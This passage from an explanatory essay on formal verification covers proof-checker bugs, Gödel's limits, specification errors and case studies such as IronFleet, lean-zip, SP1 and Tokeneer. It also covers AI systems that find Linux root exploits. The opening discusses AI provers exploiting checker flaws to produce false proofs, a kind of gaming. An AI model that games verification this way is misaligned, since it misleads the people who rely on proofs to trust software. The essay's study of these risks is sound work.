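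In the invented case with a 2% risk from the specification, 0.1% from the checker and 1% from the environment, suppose there is a 20% chance that the checker has a flaw and a 50% chance that the prover exploits it. The risk from the checker then rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the total from 3.1% to 13%, slightly worse than the 12.6% for the same program with no proof. Halving the specification risk would now remove one percentage point, while a perfect checker would remove ten. The total is an upper limit because a false proof does no harm if the program happens to be correct.

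This may overstate the danger. Lean's developers can run the same models against their own checker, and each bug they fix is gone for every later proof. Many of the exploits also look strange. Ordinary authors have no reason to send half-built definitions straight to the checker, so people can reject proofs that do, although this only works against tricks that someone has already thought of.

### Smaller cores and more checkers

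Paulson's question of why it is all in the kernel is about how much a checker should do. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for types that contain themselves inside other types, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules. HOL Light, a proof assistant that John Harrison wrote in the tradition of LCF, has a kernel of a few hundred lines, with ten rules and three axioms. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs the type from more basic ones and proves that it behaves like a tree, so a bug in that program can't produce a false theorem.

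This argument seems right about the Collatz bug. A small core makes a checker somewhat slower, because it has to derive facts that a larger checker has built in, and it doesn't remove every risk. Circular definitions still led to a contradiction in Isabelle, which comes from the same tradition. HOL Light depended on OCaml, which for years allowed programs to alter a piece of text after creating it. A user could exploit this to change the name of a constant in a theorem that the core had already approved.

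Lean's developers have put more effort into having many checkers. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, tests them on both valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Of these, 27, including nanoda, lean4lean and the official checker, accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, while the other nine accepted at least one. Many of the tests come from known mistakes, so a perfect score doesn't rule out new ones.

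Extra checkers no longer need to be slow. The official checker took 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest checker took 63 seconds. But some checkers share a common origin. Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean describes it as derived directly from the official checker and not really independent, which is why it had the Collatz bug. Even for checkers with nothing in common, multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. Two unrelated bugs would hardly ever affect the same proof by accident, but someone who knows of both can write a proof that exploits them, as the Collatz proof showed.

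### Checkers with proofs of their own

Researchers have also formally verified proof checkers. In the MetaCoq project, Sozeau and colleagues described Rocq's logic in Rocq, wrote a new checker for its central part, and proved that this checker accepts only what the logic allows. Their 2020 version left out the module system and assumed that evaluating an expression always ends. These gaps matter because Rocq has had soundness bugs in its module system and in its check that functions finish.

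Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues went further in *Candle: A Verified Implementation of HOL Light* (2022). They wrote Candle, a version of HOL Light, in CakeML and proved in HOL4 that every theorem it produces is true according to the mathematical meaning of the logic. Because CakeML's compiler has also been proved correct, the result covers the machine code that runs. A counter overflow or a clash of names in Candle's core would have made the proof fail. Users still have to trust HOL4, the hardware and the description of the logic.

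Lean has no equivalent yet. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean partly to prove things about it, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports correctness proofs for parts of the checker. The work uncovered one soundness bug in Lean. But the proofs did not cover the code for nested types that lean4lean took from the official checker, and the Collatz bug went unnoticed in that code.

### What Gödel's theorem forbids

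A proof assistant cannot end all doubt by verifying its own checker. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, covers any formal theory that has precise rules and is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it has no proof of False, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose a checker accepts exactly the proofs that a theory *T* allows. The statement "everything this checker accepts is true" implies that *T* is consistent, because otherwise the checker would accept a proof of False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *T* can't prove that statement unless *T* is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof of the statement in *T* would not be reassuring.

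Gödel's theorem still allows *T* to prove a weaker but very useful result, that a checker follows *T*'s rules exactly. This would rule out bugs like the overflowing counter, the stored answers and the unchecked parameter, in which a program departed from the logic it was supposed to apply. Nearly all known soundness bugs are of this sort. Rocq's list has only a few entries in which the rules themselves conflicted with an axiom people wanted to add.

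A stronger theory can also prove that a weaker one is consistent. Harrison did this in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). He used HOL Light's full logic to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that infinite collections exist. He then added an axiom that a much larger infinite collection exists and proved the consistency of the full logic. A proof in a stronger logic will hardly persuade someone who doubts the full one, but the exercise does test whether the code matches the intended meaning.

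For many safety properties, users of a proof need only know that the theory *T* behind it is consistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives the argument. Suppose *T* proves that no input makes a program break a certain rule, but some input does. Running the program on that input shows the violation in a finite number of steps, and *T* can reproduce those steps as a proof. *T* then proves both that a violation exists and that none does, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false statement of this kind about its model of the program.

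Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's theory is consistent if ordinary set theory, with some additional very large infinite sets, is consistent. Mathematicians have studied those sets for about a century without finding a contradiction. The proof concerned Lean's theory before the Lean 4 rewrite. According to the abstract of the talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (January 2026), nobody had yet written a machine-checkable version of Lean's soundness proof.

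Gödel's limit is more of a problem for Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that keeps its goals while it rewrites itself. Before handing over to a successor, such a system would need to establish that it can rely on whatever the successor proves. If both use the theory *T*, this requires the principle "if *T* proves a statement, the statement is true". Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, shows that *T* can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright. The system therefore can't adopt the principle in general, and can't approve a successor without first checking the successor's proofs one by one.

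Ramana Kumar, who later wrote the Collatz "disproof", and Benja Fallenstein implemented the principle in HOL4 in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), but they had to assume that a certain very large infinite set exists. They used the set to build a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic, and showed that a statement means the same thing inside the model as outside it. Anything provable is true in the model, so it is also true outside it. To handle systems that replace themselves, they had to assume an endless sequence of such sets, each larger than the one before.

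## Where do errors remain in verified software?

None of the known failures of CompCert or seL4 came from a flaw in a proof checker. They came from other parts of the trusted base, and other verified systems have failed in similar ways. The errors fall into four kinds:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The proof is about behaviour that nobody wanted | A theorem says that an instruction for loading four bytes loads one |
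| Incomplete specification | The program may do harmful things without breaking any stated rule | A sorting program may lose some of the numbers |
| False environment model | The world does something that the proof assumed it would not | A network delivers the same message twice |
| Failure of unproved code or tools | Something around the proved code has an ordinary bug | A server erases its old backup before saving the new one |

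In the three-term bound, both kinds of specification error count towards P(*S*). False environment models and failures of unproved code count towards P(*E*), apart from flaws in the proof checker, which have their own term.

### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

Many specifications consist of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. The proof shows that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end.

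A common beginner's specification for sorting requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote this specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, so a program given 1, 6, 7, 2 could return 1, 42, 100 and satisfy it. Their own program always returned an empty list and still passed verification.

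A postcondition that demands too much is easier to notice than one that demands too little. If a postcondition required the output to be in order and also identical to the input, no program could satisfy it for 3, 1, 2. The proof would fail, and the developers would know that something was wrong, although they might spend a long time looking for the mistake in the code. A postcondition that demands too little only makes the proof easier, so developers have no reason to look for a mistake.

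A specification can also fail because its precondition is too strict. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, gives the extreme case of a precondition that no input satisfies. Every program then passes, because there is nothing to check. The claim that the program meets its specification is vacuously true, in the way that "all my yachts are insured" is true of someone with no yachts. In January 2022 the company Notional Finance found that someone could spend the same money twice through one of its smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. The contract had been verified, but part of its specification was vacuous.

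### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system spreads a service over several computers so that the service keeps working when one fails. The computers follow a protocol to agree on what has happened and in what order, and these protocols are very hard to implement correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, disrupted the network and the file system while the programs ran, and checked whether each bug found in one system also occurred in the others.

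"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in interface code, which connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in verification tools and two were in specifications. The search found none in the proved protocols, although it lasted more than eight months and targeted protocol bugs in particular.

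Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In Chapar, the proof of the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the interface code sent messages by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A late copy of an old update could then overwrite a newer one. This bug could count as a false environment model or as bad interface code, since better interface code would have made the assumption true. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no interface bugs.

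One crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from a proved program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server had to send it the missing requests. A function in Verdi listed them by calling itself once for each request, which used up the memory reserved for such calls and crashed the leading server. The proof covered the function's result but not how much memory it needed.

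The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program report success when the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading after a message that listed no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported the crash. The downloadable copy of IronFleet contained incompatible files that made the prover crash, so a developer using it could have "verified" any program, correct or not. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs worked correctly.

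IronFleet's specification also allowed a server to carry out the same request, such as a payment, twice. The code prevented this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

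For comparison, the team sorted a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing totals, because these systems are larger, do much more and have far more users. The comparison suggests, though, that the proofs prevented a kind of bug that experienced programmers still make. But about 70% of the bugs were in data storage on single machines and in management tools, so proving the protocols correct would have left most of the known bugs in place.

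### A hundred million attempts to crash lean-zip

lean-zip is a Lean program for compressing files, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a researcher asked Claude to find faults in lean-zip in April 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on similar software. In 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, it found no memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults.

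One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, calculated with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 at 2^64. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The sum is then 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then let the program read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug.

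The other fault was in the code that reads a ZIP file's description of its contents, a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved any theorems about. The code did not check the size given in the description, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

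The clean result for the rest is good evidence that lean-zip is hard to attack, but weaker evidence for its proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs, and the unproved file reader had none of its own. The theorem above also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker will send specially crafted files. And a fuzzer that looks for crashes will usually miss wrong answers, which are what the theorem rules out.

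### The case that SP1's theorem left out

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it did so correctly, so that other people don't have to run the program again. Ethereum developers follow such systems closely. Unlike a proof in Lean, each of these proofs concerns a single run of a program, and people can trust it only if SP1's rules for every instruction are right. If the rules for addition allowed 2 + 2 = 5, someone could produce a convincing proof of a false result.

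In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify SP1's rules for 62 instructions against the official specification of RISC-V, the processor design that SP1 imitates. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes what happened when people ran the official RISC-V tests. SP1 passed 62 of the 64. One failure was an instruction that Succinct had never implemented. The other was JALR, an instruction for jumping to another place in the program, which should work like this:

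1. Add a constant to a number held in a register.
2. If the sum is odd, subtract 1. (The official wording is to set the lowest bit to zero.)
3. Continue the program at the resulting address.

SP1 omitted the subtraction and required the sum itself to be divisible by 4. When the sum is 1,001, a RISC-V program should continue at address 1,000, but SP1 rejected the sum and crashed.

Lean had accepted a true theorem about JALR, but the theorem assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4, which excluded every input that triggers the bug. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove this assumption. The project had also set out to prove only that every step SP1 accepts is correct, not that SP1 accepts every correct step. An attacker therefore could not have used the bug to pass off a false result, but might have used it to halt the system. Compilers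 almost never produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0.

Alex Hicks, who had learned of the bug, then gave an AI agent the JALR case as an example and had it list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. The final count was that 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. The other 11 were:

| Instructions | Problem |
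|---|---|
| JALR | The theorem excludes some valid inputs |
| SLTI (a comparison) | The theorem is vacuous |
| LUI, AUIPC and LD | There is no theorem |
| LB and LBU (load one byte) | The proof is unfinished |
| LH, LHU, LW and LWU (load two or four bytes) | The proof is unfinished, and the theorem describes loading one byte |

A copying mistake made the SLTI theorem vacuous by having it assume that a certain value was both 0 and 1. SP1's rules for SLTI were correct, and the theorem was easy to repair. But before the repair, a later change could have broken the instruction without making any proof fail.

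SP1's verifiers started with an unusually good specification, a machine-readable one that the RISC-V organisation maintains. Their mistakes were in the few lines that connected it to SP1. Lean could not detect them because a theorem with an unwanted assumption or the wrong number of bytes is still a valid theorem.

### A true theorem about Wi-Fi

WPA2, long the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, uses a four-message "handshake" to give a device and an access point a shared secret key, then encrypts their traffic with that key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret. Others had proved the encryption secure, provided that nobody reuses a packet number with the same key.

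The condition about packet numbers matters because of how the encryption works. The device combines the key with a packet number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, *k*, and adds it to the message *m* bit by bit without carrying. Written with the symbol ⊕, the encrypted message is *m* ⊕ *k*. Adding the same bits twice cancels them out, so if a device uses *k* for two messages, anyone who intercepts both can calculate

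(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

An eavesdropper who can guess *m*₁ can then work out *m*₂ without knowing the key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make devices repeat their packet numbers:

1. A phone receives the third message of the handshake, installs the key and sets its packet number to 0.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, in which the phone confirms this.
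3. The phone begins to send encrypted data.
4. The access point has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
5. The phone installs the same key again and resets its packet number to 0. Its next packets reuse the earlier streams of bits.

In a key reinstallation attack, the attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake remained true. The theorem about encryption also remained true, because it applied only under a condition that the attack broke. Users also needed a guarantee that a device never installs the same key twice, which neither proof covered. In a conference talk on *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) pointed out that the two parts had been proved separately but not in combination.

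Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) partly blames the Wi-Fi standard for the KRACK vulnerability. Researchers could not easily obtain the standard, and it did not formally describe when a device should accept each message, so programmers had to rely on fragments of informal code. The post adds that protocols this complex are close to the limit of what people can reason about, and calls for machines to do that reasoning.

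Informal reasoning about the repairs failed as well. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both the fix they had first suggested and the slightly different one that the standards body had adopted. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to include the attacks. The model covered the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode that attackers had exploited, and it let the attacker make use of repeated packet numbers. An automated prover found the known attacks in the unrepaired protocol and proved that the keys stay secret when some of the later repairs are included. The proof covers the protocol's design, which a programmer could still implement badly.

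### Ways to test a specification

Testers have several ways to look for mistakes in a specification.

The simplest way to test a specification is to prove something that ought to follow from it. For the faulty sorting specification, a tester might state that 42, 500 is not an acceptable result for the input 42, 1, 500, because the 1 is missing. The verifier fails to prove this. The tester then states the opposite, that 42, 500 is acceptable, and the verifier proves it, which confirms the mistake. Fonseca and colleagues similarly combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value, because the specification let the server repeat the request. Such proofs tend to be easy because they concern particular cases. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for small specifications with deliberate mistakes, and only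 21 needed manual help, usually a line or two.

Testers can also run the specification on many inputs paired with right and wrong outputs and see which pairs it accepts. Proofs and Intuitions reports that this method, which takes little effort, found incomplete specifications in 10% of the cases in leading benchmarks for AI systems that write verified code, even though researchers had published those benchmarks as reference answers. The method misses a mistake if no generated example involves it.

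Mutation means making small changes and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. If testers make the program do something wrong and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too lenient. Fonseca and colleagues automated the search for changes like their seven-line one. Finding one took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on which of three functions they altered. Goldweber and colleagues made the specification stricter instead. For example, they might replace "no larger than the next" with "smaller than the next" in the faulty sorting specification. The program that returns an empty list still satisfies the stricter version, which suggests that the original was too lenient. Of the 61 stricter specifications that their programs still satisfied, 13 were false alarms, where the original was lenient on purpose.

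The IronSpec toolkit combines mutation and proofs of expected consequences with an automatic check for obvious gaps, such as a postcondition that never mentions the input. It helped uncover ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, with at least one in each. The automatic check gave the first hint of five, proofs of expected consequences revealed three, and mutation led to the other two. One system was an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have accepted a program that "encrypted" every message as a single zero byte. Another was a file server that could have satisfied its specification by always returning an error.

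In the five cases that the automatic check flagged, the code appeared to be correct, so these were gaps that could have let a later mistake through. Finding these problems took little work compared with the original proofs. Finding the file server's bug took one or two hours, and writing a full set of tests took at most several days for the largest systems, even though the testers had not built those systems.

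Another method is to write the specification twice and prove that the two versions agree. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) did this with VERINA, a set of 189 programming problems with human-written specifications. An AI system wrote a second version of each specification from the problem's plain-English description, and the researchers used Lean to check whether the two versions had equivalent preconditions and, for inputs that satisfied them, equivalent postconditions. They judged 169 of 188 AI-written versions correct or defensible and found genuine errors in five, or 2.6%. The human-written versions turned out to be inconsistent at a higher rate.

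Agreement is reassuring only if the two writers would make different mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a similar set of problems, suggests that people and AI systems make somewhat different ones. The human-written specifications often contained slips of notation, such as formulas that grouped their parts in an unintended way, like reading 2 + 3 × 4 as 20. Claude made only two errors of that general kind, and more often left out or misstated a requirement. Comparing a human version with Claude's should therefore catch many slips of notation, but may be less help with requirements that the English description never mentioned.

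### When a specification is easier to get right than code

A specification can leave out how the program works. Sorting must put the elements in order and keep the same elements, whether the program uses a simple method or an intricate one like TimSort. A specification that many projects share, like the one for RISC-V, also gets many readers.

A specification can be useful without being perfect. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can fail only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides it. If a program has 40 mistakes spread evenly and its specification fails to constrain one twentieth of what the program does, verification would miss about two of them. The number may be higher in practice, because a programmer who forgets about repeated requests while writing the code may well forget about them in the specification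 too. This is a good reason to have different people write the code and the specification, or at least to have someone else test the specification.

Specifications lose much of this advantage when the output has many parts. Four of the five bugs that IronSpec's automatic check flagged were in specifications that described only some parts of a complicated result. Specifications also lose much of the advantage when people disagree about what the software should do, as the IronFleet developers and their testers did, or when the only description of what it should do is a Wi-Fi standard of more than 3,000 pages. It may be even harder to write down what people want from an AI system.

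Specifying a system's environment seems to be harder than specifying its goal. Two of the systems that Goldweber and colleagues tested help computers on a blockchain agree even when some of them are malicious. Their mutation tests found no weaknesses in either system's main safety property. The bugs were mostly in the descriptions of what a malicious computer can do. The specification of one system, QBFT, did not let attackers reuse signed data they had received, which any real attacker could do. Two other mistakes let computers send messages with signatures they could not have had. The three mistakes largely cancelled out, so the proof succeeded, but it failed when the testers corrected only the restriction on attackers.

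## How large is the gain, and can it be measured?

Verified software still has defects, so measuring the gain means estimating how many more it would have had without proofs. A fair experiment would give the same task to many similar teams, have half of them verify their programs, and count the failures over years of similar use. Nobody has done this for software of realistic size. Proving seL4 correct took about 11 person-years, and few sponsors would fund twenty such projects.

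Researchers instead compare finished products, which differ in many ways besides whether they were verified. Verified programs are usually small and simple. Their developers leave out features that would be hard to verify, such as loop optimisations in CompCert or several processors running seL4's code at once, and ordinary programmers make many of their mistakes in such features. Verified programs also change slowly, because each change may break a proof, so they contain less new code that nobody has used yet. They are built by specialists, and someone able to spend years on proofs in Isabelle may write unusually good C anyway. Publication adds another bias, because teams that give up on a proof rarely write about the program.

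It is hard to decide whether to count simplicity as a gain from verification. The seL4 team simplified their kernel to be able to prove it correct, so verification deserves some credit for any bugs the simplification prevented. But another team could simplify its kernel in the same way without proving it correct.

Discipline alone can greatly reduce defects. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Overview* gives an average of 1.05 defects per thousand lines for engineers at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model, which rates how disciplined an organisation's software processes are and doesn't require proofs. That is about a quarter of the median of 4.3 for published projects.

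### One project, two ways of designing

Comparing parts of a single project removes some of these differences. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied an air-traffic information system with about 200,000 lines of C. Praxis, a British company specialising in critical software, had built it for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Praxis designed some parts in formal notations and others informally, under the same managers and for the same customer.

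Tian (2014) goes through the results in *Empirical Software Engineering*, a set of course notes. There were about 3,000 fault reports before delivery in June 1992. Pfleeger and Hatton traced each one to the modules that the engineers changed in response, and found no significant difference between the formally and informally designed parts. But tests of individual modules found fewer faults in the formally designed parts, and those parts needed fewer changes after delivery. Praxis put the whole system at about 0.75 defects per thousand lines after delivery.

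These results are hard to interpret because Praxis chose the design method to suit the task. For example, it described the user interface in informal pseudocode, and users may ask for more changes to an interface than to the code behind it. An audit also found that the modules were simple and loosely connected. It did not attribute these traits to the design methods, but they could explain much of the system's quality. Tian calls the overall result inconclusive, with some indications in favour of formal methods. Pfleeger and Hatton themselves complained that people usually think of evaluating a method only after using it, when careful measurement may be impossible.

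Experiments with students have a similar problem. *Comments on Formal Methods Application* discusses one by Sobel and Clarkson, in which students who used formal analysis wrote better programs. But they had also studied formal methods, and the experimenters reported that the students had become better at solving complex problems. Either the analysis or the extra training could have improved their programs.

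### A door controller and its five defects

In a better-documented trial, the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, a system that checks a person's smartcard and fingerprint before unlocking the door to a secure room. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on it. They wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a mathematical notation, and a 9,939-line core program in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. They proved that the core was free of most run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and that it had some of the required security properties. They did not prove that it did everything in the specification.

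In 2006 the team reported no defects since delivery. The whole project became public in 2008. Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, was "not impressed" by the part he examined and found a defect in less than an hour. The program was supposed to keep track of any serious fault in its security log, but one line used "and" where it needed "or", so successfully deleting a log file could erase the record of an earlier fault. AdaCore's project page later listed four defects, and Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, counted five.

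Five defects in 9,939 lines is a rate of 0.5 per thousand. More people had examined the program since 2006, with better tools, but the program itself had not become worse. Two of the five defects were harmless in the program as it stood. Barnes says that newer versions of the proof tools would have caught one of the other three, proving the remaining security properties would have caught another, and checking which lines the tests had exercised could have revealed the third. As with seL4 and CompCert, the defects were outside what the team had proved. Because of one serious defect, an administrator could stop the program with a badly written configuration file while the door was open.

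The same engineers also wrote 3,697 lines of support code using good ordinary practice but no formal methods, and reviewers later found the project's most significant errors in that code. Talent can't explain the difference, because the same people wrote both parts, but they also took more care over the core. They spent more than twice as much time on each line of it, producing 38 lines per day, counting all the work, compared with 88 for the support code. The support code also had a different job, which was to connect the core to simulated devices.

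Barnes, who worked for Praxis's successor, thinks many of the benefits of formal notation come before anyone proves anything, because writing a precise description forces people to notice cases they have forgotten. Tokeneer is therefore better evidence for the whole way of working than for proof in particular.

Estimates of the gain vary widely with the product and the baseline:

| Software | Defects per thousand lines | Compared with the median | Compared with the top maturity level |
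|---|---|---|---|
| Median of published projects | 4.3 | Same | 4 times as many |
| Top maturity level | 1.05 | A quarter | Same |
| Air-traffic system | 0.75 | A sixth | Two thirds |
| Tokeneer core, by 2011 | 0.5 | A ninth | Half |
| Smartcard security system | 0.04 | Less than a hundredth | A twenty-sixth |

The last figure is the developer's own, from slides by Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006). *Experiments Suggest High-Level Formal Models and Automated Code Synthesis Significantly Increase Dependability* (Green and Westfold, 2001) suggests that formal models and automatically generated code might reduce error rates by a factor of 2 to 20. The table's figures are compatible with that range, but also with gains well outside it.

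While proving seL4 correct, its developers found 144 bugs that testing and early use had missed, or nearly 17 per thousand lines of C. These bugs are better evidence about proof itself, because the people and the code stayed the same. Longer testing would have found some of them too, so the count is an upper estimate of what the proof added.

### Nearly a thousand ways into Linux

AI systems that search for security holes allow another comparison. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated system that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1.2 million. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the system began with 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and wrote working attacks for the 948. Nobody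 has reported a flaw in the code that seL4's proofs cover.

However, Linux is much larger, with around 40 million lines of source code (TechSpot, 2026), so its 948 flaws amount to about one per 42,000 lines. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 verified lines of seL4 would contain 0.24 such flaws on average. If flaws occur at random, the chance of seL4 having none is e^(−0.24), or 79%. So seL4 would probably have had no flaw of this kind even if its code were no better than Linux's.

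But 40 million is probably the wrong number of lines. OpenAI ran its tests on virtual machines with a standard version of Linux, and much of the source code consists of drivers for hardware that such machines don't have. The result depends on how much code the flaws came from:

| Lines of Linux that produced the 948 flaws | Expected flaws in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.24 | 79% |
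| 10 million | 0.95 | 39% |
| 3 million | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1 million | 9.5 | 0.008% |

A clean record for seL4 would therefore be surprising only if the flaws came from about three million lines or fewer. Heiser's rule of thumb predicts 10 to 30 bugs in code the size of seL4, which makes the record look much more impressive. But the rule counts bugs of every kind, and most bugs do not give an attacker control of the machine.

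The number of flaws found also depends on the tool used to search for them. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690. Three months later the newer model found more than five times as many, although Linux's developers had been repairing the code since then. TechSpot reports that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 as AI searches spread, though most were minor or in obsolete drivers. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, describes a flaw that gave attackers full control in about five seconds. It had gone unnoticed for some 15 years, even though Linux is one of the world's most heavily used programs.

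A fairer comparison would require equal effort per line of code. OpenAI's run cost about three cents per line of Linux, which would come to about $300 for a program the size of seL4's verified code. The announcement of the 2026 seL4 audit gives no figure for the effort spent on that code. Until someone publishes one, the better comparison is between seL4's verified and unverified configurations.

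### What a clean run of tests can show

Counting bugs gives harmless ones the same weight as serious ones. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) compiled 309 real software packages with and without each of 27 miscompilation bugs that Csmith and other fuzzers had found in Clang and LLVM. Almost half of the bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, but the packages' own tests failed only twice. Another 18 bugs, which users or a verification tool had found, caused one test failure. So a compiler can have many more bugs than CompCert with little effect on most users, though an aircraft maker may not want to accept even a small effect.

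Testers can instead estimate how often a program fails. The calculation behind Regehr's million clean results for CompCert works for any number *n* of independently chosen inputs. The largest failure rate *p* that remains reasonably plausible is the one at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. The 105.8 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip found no memory errors in its own code, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of such an error per run is about 2.8 in 100 million.

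This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a program fails only when a 64-bit input equals one particular number. It would almost certainly pass 105.8 million random tests, but an attacker who had read the code could make it fail on the first attempt. Many fuzzers also create new inputs by altering earlier ones, so their runs aren't independent and the formula is only a rough guide.

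Tokeneer's independent testers simulated a year of use in about two weeks, with normal days, power cuts and configuration changes in realistic proportions. Barnes and colleagues report that reliability was above 99.99%, with 90% confidence, but only for those scenarios. The program had at least five defects at the time, but few of the simulated events would have triggered them.

Testing cannot establish much higher reliability. Designers of passenger aircraft commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in the early 1990s that nobody can establish such a rate for software by running it. By the 3/*n* rule, doing so would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. If the program fails and the engineers repair it, they have a new program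 and must start the test again.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to plot how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and extend the curve. But confirming that the curve still holds at one failure in a billion hours needs the same impossible amount of data. Another is to have separate teams each write a program for the same task. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testers can check each program's failure rate in 300,000 hours, which takes less than two weeks on 1,000 computers. But it is difficult to show that the failures are independent.

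### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to examine simulated radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

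Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Students at both universities had made some of the same mistakes. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a program rounds the numbers.

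Having several programs still helped. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times in a million, 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

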